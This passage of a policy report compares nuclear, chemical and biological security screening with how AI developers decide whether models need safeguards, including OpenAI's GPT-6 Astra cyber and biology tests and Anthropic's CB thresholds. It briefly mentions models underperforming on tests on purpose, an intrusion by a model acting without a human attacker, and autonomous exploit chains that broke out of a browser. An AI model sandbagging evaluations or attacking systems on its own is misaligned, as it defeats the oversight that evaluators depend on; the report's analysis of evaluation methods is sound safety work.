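The rule itself may soon change. In June 2026, the NRC proposed in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) that operators could choose to base their security on "achievable target sets". A target set would be achievable if it met three conditions:

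- The attackers in the design basis threat could destroy or disable it.
- Nobody could correct the damage in time to prevent a release above the dose limits.
- Its loss would irreversibly lead to such a release.

The aim would change from preventing core damage to preventing a release above those limits from any source, so the rule would also suit new reactors without a conventional core. An operator that could show there were no achievable target sets, without relying on guards, alarms or staff action, would be exempt from the rest of section 73.55. Some other rules, such as those on cybersecurity, would still apply where relevant. An operator that needed active measures to show this would have to maintain them, but could limit its security programme to what those measures require.

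The NRC's proposed exemption resembles the IAEA's first screen in that both can release a site from detailed security rules. However, the IAEA assumes that the attack succeeds, while the NRC would consider only attacks within the design basis threat. A reactor that holds too little material to cause serious harm would pass both tests. One that could cause serious harm but is too difficult for the assumed attackers to damage could pass only the NRC's, and might have no guards of its own if the assumption about attackers later changed.

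The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US campaign group, opposes the plan in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), arguing that the changes are meant to save plant owners money and would let them weaken security dramatically. The NRC estimates that the industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, but it says that plants would remain adequately protected. The criticism is strongest where the exemption depends on the assumed attacker, though the ban on counting active measures makes the full exemption harder to obtain. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

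### Calculating whether a defence works

Target sets show what to protect, but not whether the protection would succeed. Analysts can estimate this from separate data on detection, delay and response. A simple version multiplies two probabilities:

P(defence succeeds) = P(guards arrive in time) × P(guards stop the attackers, given that they arrive in time)

Detecting attackers helps only if they still need more time to finish than the guards need to reach them. Suppose, for example, that attackers have to pass three sensors and the guards need five minutes to respond.

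| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time the attackers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0.5 | 10 minutes |
| Middle | 0.6 | 7 minutes |
| Inner | 0.9 | 2 minutes |

The inner sensor is the most sensitive, but its alarm comes too late. The chance that at least one of the other two detects the attackers is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.8, if they work independently. If guards who arrive in time have a 90% chance of stopping the attackers, the defence succeeds with probability 0.72. A perfect inner sensor would not change this result. If the guards took eight minutes instead of five, only the outer sensor would give them enough warning, and the probability of success would fall to 0.45.

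An analyst can repeat this calculation for hundreds of routes with little effort, or see what a faster response would achieve before anyone pays for it. But the method is component-based and shares the weaknesses of the product rule. One power failure might disable both useful sensors, and the result covers only the routes the analyst has entered. The data may also come from tests in good conditions, or not account for a guard who sees an alarm and decides it is false.

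### Force-on-force exercises

A force-on-force exercise tests the whole defence against a mock attack. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, its inspectors first work through attack scenarios on a model of the plant and use the results to plan attacks on possible weak points. A trained team then tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, while the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides use simulated weapons, and a second team of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

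Such an exercise can reveal problems that separate tests would miss. Guards who are quick individually may get in each other's way, or a plan may depend on a message that arrives too late. The attackers can also react to what the guards do, whereas in a basic calculation their route and times are fixed.

The exercises are also artificial. In *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the NRC says it gives plants advance notice for safety and practical reasons. Because the guards know an exercise is coming, it cannot show how they would respond to a surprise attack. Nobody can use real force, so someone has to judge what the simulated weapons would have done. The attackers also stay within the design basis threat, so a successful defense is little evidence that the guards could stop a stronger enemy.

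There are also few exercises. The NRC has run these inspections since 1991. It inspected each site about once every eight years before the attacks of September 2001, and once every three years under the programme it completed in 2004. As with the cyber simulations, so few results leave a wide margin of error. However, planners choose scenarios to expose weaknesses, and success against a well-chosen attack is better evidence than success against a random one.

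The two methods can correct each other. Calculations can show which of many routes to test in an exercise, and an exercise can show whether the guards really respond in five minutes. But they share two weaknesses. Both usually assume the attackers described in the design basis threat, and both start from the plant's target sets. If the analysts missed a dangerous combination, the calculation will leave it out and the mock attackers will probably not be told to try it.

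### Who runs the test

In April 2026 the NRC approved large changes to its security inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant operators will lead the force-on-force exercises after 2028, while the NRC will observe one exercise and continue to choose the target. The NRC will also stop labelling results "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". NRC official Jeremy Groom argued that operators' knowledge of their plants would make the scenarios more realistic, and that both sides would learn more if they did not have to think about winning.

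Both arguments are reasonable, but the changes weaken the exercises as independent evidence. An operator that helps to plan the attack has an interest in the result. The NRC previously controlled the exercise design and kept the mock attackers separate from the plant's guards to avoid conflicts of interest. Without a common label for the result, it will also be harder to compare plants or to tell whether defences are improving. An exercise meant mainly for training doesn't need a verdict, but a regulator still has to decide whether a plant is adequately protected.

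The overhaul also retires the separate inspection procedure for reviewing target sets. According to Nuclear News, two broader procedures will take over the most important parts of eight old ones, and the annual hours of basic security inspection at a plant will fall from 287 to between 149 and 170. The NRC says the new approach focuses on the issues that matter most to security. Whether it does will depend partly on how closely inspectors keep checking the target sets, because a mistake in them would affect both the calculations and the exercises.

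## Can the screening used in security regimes work for AI models?

The nuclear method starts from a known amount of material at a known site. US regulators of chemicals and biological research had less information to start from, because many ordinary businesses hold dangerous chemicals and scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce. They began with lists of substances, organisms and effects. AI evaluators could borrow ideas from both approaches.

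### Chemical sites: a list and a quantity

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) governed security at high-risk US chemical sites from 2007 to 2023. The Department of Homeland Security's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) lists "chemicals of interest" with threshold quantities. The list has about 300 chemicals, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' article *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. A site that held at least the threshold quantity of a listed chemical had 60 days to complete a questionnaire called a Top-Screen.

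If a site reached the threshold, its owner had to answer questions, which the Department used to decide whether the site was high-risk, meaning that an attack could seriously harm human life, national security or the economy. *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, in the online federal code (eCFR), then required a high-risk site to assess its vulnerabilities, including the possible attackers and its existing defences. The Department used that assessment to confirm which of four risk tiers the site belonged in, and the site had to write a security plan. About 3,200 sites were classed as high-risk when the programme ended.

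The thresholds depend on how an attacker might use the chemical. For sulphur dioxide, the threshold is 5,000 pounds if the concern is a release at the site and 500 pounds if the concern is theft. For theft, only gas in transport packaging counts, because thieves need something they can move.

For releases, CFATS requires a site to add up its stock across all its processes, because the Department of Homeland Security reasoned that terrorists would probably release material from several vessels. The Environmental Protection Agency's accident rules count each process separately and assume that the worst accident would empty the largest vessel. If the threshold is 5,000 pounds, a site with 2,000 pounds in each of three processes is therefore covered by CFATS but not by the accident rules.

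This first screen cheaply catches large stocks of known chemicals before any inspector visits. It misses unlisted chemicals and stocks just below a threshold. Congress also excluded some sites regardless of what they hold, including public water systems and military facilities. The Department could fill part of the gap by ordering a site to complete a Top-Screen even if it held nothing on the list, for example after receiving intelligence that terrorists were interested in a particular chemical.

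The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) were still in the federal code in August 2026, but nobody could enforce them because Congress had let the legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House voted 409–1 for a two-year extension, but the Senate never considered it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can no longer make sites report their chemicals or admit inspectors. The Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Security* (2026) confirms that the programme has ended and that high-risk sites now manage their own risks.

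The lapse also shows how quickly this kind of screen goes out of date. About four months later, CISA estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*.

### Biological research: from lists to effects

US oversight of "dual-use" biology research, which could serve both useful and harmful purposes, has combined lists of dangerous agents, lists of worrying experimental effects, and a judgement of how serious the consequences could be. The balance between the three has recently changed. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that a policy dated 20 July 2026 replaced the 2024 rules, which relied mainly on lists.

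The new policy can apply to any biological agent. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which must meet two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving a listed effect, such as making an agent spread more easily. It must also be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. The first condition concerns a component of a possible harm, and the second requires a judgement about the outcome.

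A university office can check a list of agents in minutes to identify work on organisms already known to be dangerous. This check misses unlisted organisms that become dangerous during an experiment. The 2026 screen is meant to catch those cases, but it requires researchers to predict what their experiments will do and how bad the result could be.

虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted tighter oversight but thinks the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could turn out to be too loose or too strict. It also says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Guidance from federal agencies, due in November 2026, may clarify the details.

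Case-by-case review is another way to deal with uncertainty. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes it for borderline projects because no set of lists can cover everything biologists might do. He also notes that the policy mostly leaves out research that remains purely computational. A project that used AI to design a dangerous agent could therefore escape the ban until someone made the agent.

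### An AI version of the procedure

The following procedure applies the nuclear order of analysis to AI models, with some additions from the chemical and biological rules. It is an illustration devised for this report and does not describe any developer's or regulator's practice.

1. Define the level of harm that matters.
2. Assume that attackers have full AI assistance and succeed, and set aside scenarios that still could not cause that much harm.
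3. For each remaining scenario, list the combinations of capabilities that would be enough to cause the harm.
4. Test the model for those capabilities.
5. Consider which actors could use them, and which barriers remain.

The first step does not depend on the technology, but its wording matters. A phrase like "significant negative consequences" leaves each reviewer to decide what is significant. A figure such as $500 million in losses is somewhat arbitrary, but reviewers can apply it more consistently.

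In the second step, "full AI assistance" means that AI does all the planning, writing and computer work as well as the best specialists could, and that no safeguard stops it. This deliberately overstates what any current model can do, so that the result will not change whenever a better model comes out.

The evaluator also has to choose the right unit to screen. Suppose an attack on a small company could cost it at most $2 million. That is far below the $500 million threshold, so a screen of single attacks would exclude the scenario. But a model can repeat an attack with little extra effort, and 250 such attacks could reach the threshold. The evaluator should therefore screen the largest campaign that AI could make possible, much as CFATS adds up the stock in all of a site's vessels.

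The third step produces something like the target sets of a nuclear plant. In the four-step pathway, suppose that an actor can either build a tool or buy a finished one:

harm = Plan and Acquire and (Build or Buy) and Deliver

Either of two combinations of capabilities is enough to cause the harm: Plan, Acquire, Build and Deliver, or Plan, Acquire, Buy and Deliver. To rule out the harm, an evaluator has to show that each combination includes at least one capability that the actor cannot complete, even with the model. Showing that the actor would fail at Deliver, or at both Build and Buy, would be sufficient.

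The fourth step could follow the chemical rules and start with a test that is easy to run and decides only whether to investigate further. A model that scored above a set level on a question set would move on to harder tests, just as a site holding more than a threshold quantity of a chemical had to complete a Top-Screen. The high score would not count as a finding that the model was dangerous.

### Steps that any actor can complete elsewhere

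Nuclear analysts assume that a site has lost its outside electricity. An AI evaluator could similarly assume that an actor has completed any step that is easy to get help with elsewhere, because a developer cannot stop people from reading a textbook, hiring a specialist or using another company's model.

The table shows how this assumption changes the results for three invented models. Each "yes" means the actor and the model together have a complete combination.

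| Model | Passes tests of | Actor has no other help | Plan and Acquire are available elsewhere | Actor can also manage Deliver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan, Acquire, Build, Buy | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Buy, Deliver | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Build | No | No | Yes |

Model 1 passes four of the five tests and Model 2 passes only two. But if anyone can get help with Plan and Acquire elsewhere, Model 2, unlike Model 1, supplies everything else the actor needs. An evaluator who counted passes, or assumed the actor had no other help, would worry less about Model 2 than about Model 1.

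The assumption also changes how a rival's model affects the evaluation. If another company's model already helps with Plan, a new model adds little uplift at that step. But the new model's help with the remaining steps matters more, because an actor can use one model for Plan and another for Deliver. A developer that mentioned only the first effect would make its model look safer than it is.

Treating a step as complete can lead an evaluator to overestimate the chance of success, especially if the step is hard. In the earlier four-step example, treating Plan and Acquire as complete raises the chance of success from 0.072 to 0.1, a modest overestimate. Treating Deliver as complete raises it to 0.36, five times the original figure. Before treating a step as complete, the evaluator therefore needs good evidence that help with it is available to the actors in question. A skilled criminal group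 may be able to buy a tool that a novice could not find or tell from a fake.

Sometimes every step in a combination will be available from other sources, so the actor could cause the harm without the model, although the model might make it quicker or cheaper. In that case, restricting the model would not remove the danger, and the main defence would have to be elsewhere.

The screening used in security regimes works for AI models if the evaluator justifies each assumption separately. Where the evidence is unclear, the evaluator can do the analysis both ways without new tests.

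### Changing the assumed actor

The nuclear procedure leaves the analysis of attackers to a late step so that its earlier findings remain valid if the threat changes. The last column of the table shows the same advantage for AI. Model 3 can help only with Build, so it completes the pathway for an organisation that already has a means of delivery, but not for a novice who has none. The evaluator can reach both conclusions from the same component tests.

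A trial of the whole pathway would be harder to reuse. If novices tried it with Model 3 and failed at Deliver, the evaluator would learn little about the organisation and would have to start again with different people. The biology trial of 153 novices has this limitation.

However, some component results depend on the actor. A model's score on a question set does not, because no human participant affects it, but a trial in which novices perform a single laboratory task is as closely tied to novices as a trial of the whole procedure. Conversely, an attack simulation that a model completes alone does not depend on a human user's skill, though it depends on the starting position and the budget.

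Adding a model's abilities to an actor's also assumes that the actor can use what the model provides. Novices often did worse with a model than the model did alone, so the table could exaggerate the danger novices pose. It could also understate the danger if users catch the model's mistakes. A "yes" in the table is a reason to test that actor and model together, while a "no" is convincing only if the missing capability is far beyond both.

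The evaluator also needs results for the steps that matter to the new actor. If the first tests covered only the bottlenecks for novices, the evaluator may have no score for the step that limits a state laboratory. This is the main reason to list capabilities before choosing an actor, even though it means running some tests that may never matter.

### A model has no inventory

The amount of radioactive material at a nuclear site limits the harm the site can cause. An AI model contains nothing comparable, and although its number of weights is finite, that number sets no known limit on the damage people could do with the model's help.

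In some scenarios, the target limits the possible harm instead. Even with AI, an attacker could not make a research reactor release more radioactive material than it holds. Someone evaluating an AI model could therefore reuse the result of the IAEA's first screen and set aside sabotage of any reactor too small to cause the defined harm. The site's inventory would have to be up to date, and the evaluator would have to consider attacks on several sites at once.

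This does not work for harms that can grow after they begin. A virus multiplies, and some malicious software copies itself, so a small starting quantity can still cause great harm. The 2026 biology policy is therefore based on what an agent could do, such as spread more easily, while the chemical rules are based on how much of a substance a site holds. For pandemics and large cyberattacks, the second step would probably rule out almost no serious scenarios.

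Even where the screen works, it can only clear a model for one scenario at a time. A nuclear site has one inventory to assess, but people can use a general model in every scenario on the list and in others nobody has thought of. The second step is therefore useful for deciding where to focus testing, but it cannot exempt a capable model from testing.

Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) draws on workshops with AI developers and nuclear security experts. For nuclear risks, it concludes that an attacker's main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge, and that testing and strengthening the security of facilities may make more sense than concentrating on AI capabilities.

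### A model has no floor plan

Developers have nothing like a plant's drawings that would show what a model can do. They find out mostly by testing it, and they may not think to test for an unexpected ability.

The third step avoids part of this problem because it lists the capabilities that a harm requires, which evaluators can study without understanding how the model works internally. For example, they can study past attacks to learn how attackers take over a network. But the capabilities they identify may be very general. The Frontier Model Forum's experts named three that could weaken nuclear security: combining scattered public information to find vulnerabilities, planning complex attacks, and manipulating people or systems. None is specific to nuclear facilities, and ordinary users need versions of all three. A chemical regulator can screen sites by checking whether they hold a listed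 substance, but a developer who screened models for some ability to plan would flag almost every advanced model.

The evaluator must therefore specify the task, and how well the model must perform it, before a capability counts towards a combination. That may require information that developers cannot see. The Frontier Model Forum points out that much of the information developers would need about nuclear threats and vulnerabilities is sensitive or classified, which makes it hard to describe pathways, design tests or set thresholds. Governments could write that part of the list themselves, or run the tests and share only the results.

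The third step can therefore still be used, but only as a provisional list. It would also need a way to handle cases the list leaves out. CFATS could screen sites that held no listed chemicals, and the 2026 biology policy sends uncertain projects for individual review. Similarly, an incident or an unexpected test result could trigger an investigation of a model even if no listed combination covered it.

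### Capabilities that change after the test

Chemical sites also change, so CFATS required high-risk sites to submit a new Top-Screen within 60 days of a material change to their operations, and otherwise about every two or three years, depending on their tier. Developers could likewise repeat the fourth step after changes such as further training, access to new tools or a much larger computing budget.

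Screening is harder to apply to AI models because a model's abilities can increase without any action by its developer. A chemical company normally knows when it has bought more chlorine, but an AI developer may not know when an outsider has written software that makes its model much better at attacking computers, as the Naptime project's tools did for GPT-4 Turbo. If the developer has published the weights, other people can also train the model further without telling anyone.

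The fourth step therefore holds only if each result has an expiry date and the developer tests the model with the best tools and training it can provide. It also helps if the model fails by a wide margin, especially if its weights are published, since the developer cannot take the model back if a later test finds a dangerous capability.

The fifth step also needs to change because an AI model, unlike a nuclear plant, may be able to attack someone by itself and mislead an inspector. The Hugging Face intrusion had no human attacker, and a model may underperform in a test on purpose. The list of actors should therefore include the model acting without human instructions, and the evaluator needs separate evidence that the model was really trying when it failed.

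With that addition, considering the actors last may be even more useful for AI than for nuclear sites. A state may keep the same assumptions about attackers for years, but a model's users can change in a day, for example when its developer opens it to the public. An evaluator who has already tested the capabilities can then reconsider the actors without waiting months for a new human trial.

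## Which measure should decide whether safeguards are needed?

Screening shows a developer which models need closer study. The developer must then decide whether to add safeguards, often when the model has high component scores, there is little evidence about outcomes and the release date is near. The published frameworks define most of their thresholds in terms of outcomes, but they allow many kinds of evidence that a model has reached one.

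### What the thresholds ask for

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and deploy them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons and more capable actors.

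Anthropic (2026) says that version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 26 May 2026, revised the CB-2 threshold to match the threat more closely. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

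Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it may have affected a decision. In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, published the following month, Anthropic judged that its newest models had not crossed CB-2. It also said that one of them, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, which sounds closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a High model, and during development as well if the model is Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the current definitions. In biology and chemistry, High means meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats, and Critical covers help for experts in developing a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

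- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The first condition describes a component, since an attacker with a working exploit still has to use it against someone, and the second describes an outcome. A model that meets either one falls in OpenAI's highest category, so a single component can be enough.

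The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its thresholds as outcomes. A model reaches the first CBRN level when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company uses early-warning tests, with an alert score set to flag a model before it reaches that level.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves more of this choice to developers. It calls for them to define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities. It lists question sets, simulations and human uplift studies among suitable methods, but does not specify which should take precedence when their results conflict.

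### GPT-6 Astra and cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI had only preliminary test results and expert assessments, but it tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet them. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September. For the 25 days in between, OpenAI applied the new controls because it could not show that the model fell short of the threshold.

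Much of the evidence came from component tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model must turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working exploits. OpenAI suspects this score is inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used one it recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

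OpenAI's own experts then ran two longer tests on real products. They gave Astra a goal, the product's source code and ordinary research tools, and intervened only for safety and to check the results. In the first test, Astra took 29 hours to build a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second test, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

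These tests are much stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, because a model cannot produce a new, working exploit for a current product by recalling leaked answers. In each test, the model completed the whole task named in OpenAI's first condition, but only for one product, and the condition requires "many" hardened systems. Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of real software and hardware and found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may be using "hardened" differently.

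There is less evidence on the second condition. Astra completed most of Irregular's attack simulations at least once, but OpenAI has published no test in which Astra attacked a well-defended organisation from start to finish. The classification therefore seems to be based mainly on exploit development. It is a reasonable precaution, though the published results do not show that Astra can develop exploits for many hardened systems.

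### GPT-6 Astra and biology

In biology, OpenAI relied on component tests alone. It assumes that laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for novices, and it used four written tests of that skill. Each has an "indicative threshold" based on experts' scores. OpenAI also calculated an upper limit on Astra's scores by counting its refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
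|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds with the adjustment and two without it. The difference comes from the tacit-knowledge test, where OpenAI counted the equivalent of 16 refusals out of 60 questions as correct. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be saturated. It treats Astra as High anyway, and says laboratory uplift studies may eventually change this conclusion.

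For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, in which models predict the results of biological experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on one test, and its best score on another was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and for three of the tests it set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. A rule-out argument needs a wide margin at a step the actor cannot avoid. Of these two tests, the one with the 0.75 threshold has the wider margin, but OpenAI describes it as only a proxy for the real design problem.

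### Claude Opus 5.5

In its online model reports, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities and finds that it does not reach CB-2. Anthropic had reached the same conclusions about the previous model, Claude Opus 5. Treating a model as CB-1 commits the company to safeguards such as automated filters, which try to block requests for help with known weapons. The company does not need proof that any novice could complete such a weapon before treating a model as CB-1.

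Anthropic combines component tests with expert judgement to make these decisions. Automated tests score single skills, and frontier models also undergo tests with human experts and participants. Anthropic used only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, because it was not at the frontier. The human tests come closer to measuring an outcome, but they produce a plan or an opinion about the model's usefulness. Nobody tests whether a team could develop a new weapon, so CB-2 decisions cannot rest on a true outcome test.

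*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the same kind of decision for another recent Anthropic model. It agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but argues that this finding relies too much on subjective assessments by a few people. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. According to the review, one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, probably understated the model's ability, and the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources. The review recommends new automated tests of the bottlenecks and independent checks by outsiders.

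An error in the assessment of a leading model can carry over to the assessments of smaller ones. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is below CB-2 because it is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, and cleared Haiku 5.5 partly because several stronger models are below the threshold. These comparisons save a lot of testing, but if Opus 5.5 is actually above CB-2, the argument for the other two also fails. The ranking is also imperfect, since Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one biology test.

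Although Opus 5.5 is below CB-2, Anthropic gave it broader safeguards than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.5, including limits on some biology research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic left these limits off Sonnet 5.5 because it estimates that the smaller model is well below Opus 5.5 in the skills needed for new weapons. In practice, Anthropic does not wait for a model to cross a threshold before adding safeguards. This fits version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, which according to *RSP Evaluations* put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk.

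### Wait for evidence of real uplift

One position is that a developer should restrict a model only after showing that it makes people better at causing harm. The thresholds are about what people can do with a model, so testing people provides the most direct evidence. Component scores have also been a poor guide. In the laboratory trial, models that scored high on questions about cloning did not help novices assemble DNA.

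Unnecessary safeguards have drawbacks too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The people affected include defenders who want to find flaws before attackers do.

Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to this position among the researchers discussed so far, because they prefer human trials. But they want proof that the effect is small before anyone claims safety, so they would reject the version that leaves a model without safeguards whenever a trial finds no significant difference.

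In practice, few uplift trials exist. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, credits only Anthropic with one. It omits OpenAI's 2024 trial, perhaps because that trial tested an older model. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The trial measured real uplift only for the Plan step. A rule that required safeguards only after a trial had shown uplift across the whole pathway would have left almost every model without them, because the trials had not been run.

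### Act on component scores

Another position is that a high component score is enough reason to add safeguards, mainly because an automated test can be finished before release, whereas a laboratory trial can take longer than the model stays on the market. Adding an unnecessary filter is also a less serious mistake than allowing an attack, because the developer can remove the filter later but cannot undo the attack.

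OpenAI takes this position in biology, as its treatment of Astra shows. Anthropic took it in May 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them. Ho and Berg thought this decision was largely justified.

The main problem with this approach is saturation. When every leading model passes the test, the policy amounts to putting safeguards on all of them. That may be acceptable if the safeguard is a narrow filter against weapons requests, but it is harder to defend if the safeguard prevents ordinary researchers from doing useful work.

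### Screen first, then test the outcome

Under the third position, evaluators use component tests to choose which models should get a slower and more realistic test. This focuses spending where the risk is highest and lets a developer lift safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Meta comes close to this position in its safety framework, where it promises further analysis after a worrying test result.

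OpenAI's handling of Astra's cyber skills followed this order too. Preliminary tests led to concern, and tests on real products helped settle the classification within a month. OpenAI could not have done the same in biology, where a realistic test takes much longer. A company can therefore reasonably act on component scores in biology but wait for a second test in cybersecurity.

### Working through the staged option

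Suppose that 100 models need a decision and 10 of them are dangerous, meaning that they would really help people cause the harm. These numbers are invented. A component screen flags 95% of the dangerous models and 40% of the safe ones:

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 dangerous models
- 0.40 × 90 = 36 safe models.

That makes 45.5 flagged models. (The fractions are averages over many such groups.) An outcome test then detects 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones:

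- 0.60 × 9.5 = 5.7 dangerous models confirmed
- 0.05 × 36 = 1.8 safe models wrongly confirmed.

The process misses 4.3 dangerous models, 0.5 at the screen and 3.8 at the outcome test. The table compares this with using either test alone.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed (of 10) | Safe models given safeguards (of 90) | Outcome tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test on every model | 4.0 | 4.5 | 100 |
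| Component screen only | 0.5 | 36 | 0 |
| Screen, then outcome test | 4.3 | 1.8 | 45.5 |

Compared with giving every model the outcome test, screening first avoids more than half of these expensive tests and misses only 0.3 additional dangerous models. It also produces fewer false alarms, because a safe model receives safeguards only if it fails both tests.

Compared with using the component screen alone, adding the outcome test removes safeguards from 34.2 safe models but also from 3.8 dangerous ones, or nine safe models for every dangerous one. If missing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should stop after the screen and keep the safeguards.

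The same numbers show that a model can test negative on the outcome test and still be as likely to be dangerous as it was before any testing. A model starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the screen flags it, the chance rises to about 21%. If the outcome test then fails to confirm the danger, the chance falls back to 10%, because 3.8 of the 38 unconfirmed models are dangerous.

These results depend heavily on the 60% detection rate. The laboratory trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A test with that detection rate would find 3.4 dangerous models and leave 6.6 missed in total. If an attack simulation could achieve a 90% detection rate, the total missed would fall to about 1.5, and an unconfirmed model would have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. The staged option therefore suits cybersecurity better than biology, at least until laboratory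 trials are larger.

### Who carries the burden of proof

The calculation so far leaves out the time before the second result arrives. Suppose the outcome test takes six months, all the models are already on the market, and the developer wants to compare policies over a year. One model in use for one month counts as one model-month.

| Rule for flagged models | Dangerous models without safeguards (model-months) | Safe models with safeguards (model-months) |
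|---|---|---|
| No safeguards until the test confirms danger | 85.8 | 10.8 |
| Safeguards during the test, then only if it confirms danger | 28.8 | 226.8 |
| Safeguards until there is good evidence of safety | 6.0 | 432.0 |

Under the first rule, all 10 dangerous models go without safeguards for the first six months and 4.3 of them do for the next six, a total of 85.8 model-months. Under the second, only the 0.5 that the screen missed go without safeguards during the test. The tests and their results are the same under both rules, but the second rule cuts the time that dangerous models spend without safeguards by two-thirds. It also keeps safe models under restrictions for 216 more model-months, or about 3.8 for each additional dangerous model-month that it covers.

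Under the third rule, one negative result is too weak to be good evidence of safety. Moving from the second rule to the third is less efficient, because it places nine safe model-months under safeguards for each dangerous one. A developer could therefore reasonably apply safeguards while waiting for a test and still lift them after a negative result. But if the possible harm is catastrophic, a ratio of nine to one may seem acceptable.

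Under the third rule, the developer needs a realistic way to show that a model is safe. Otherwise the safeguards will be permanent, whatever the outcome test finds. Suppose the developer may lift the safeguards once the chance of danger falls below 1%. With the original 60% detection rate, a flagged model would need four negative tests in a row, which would take two years at six months each. Repeated tests with the same method might also all miss the same danger, so a single larger or more realistic trial would probably give better evidence.

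The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, shows one way to assign the burden. Under it, a company team would upgrade a model to ASL-3 safeguards while it was still assessing whether the model needed stronger ones. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in August 2026, and because it had not yet released the model, the public did not lose anything it already had.

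A developer that does not release a model avoids having to choose between the first two rules for outside users, but it still has to choose for its own staff. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside an evaluation, before any release, which is a good reason for OpenAI's requirement that Critical models also have safeguards during development.

### Cost and speed

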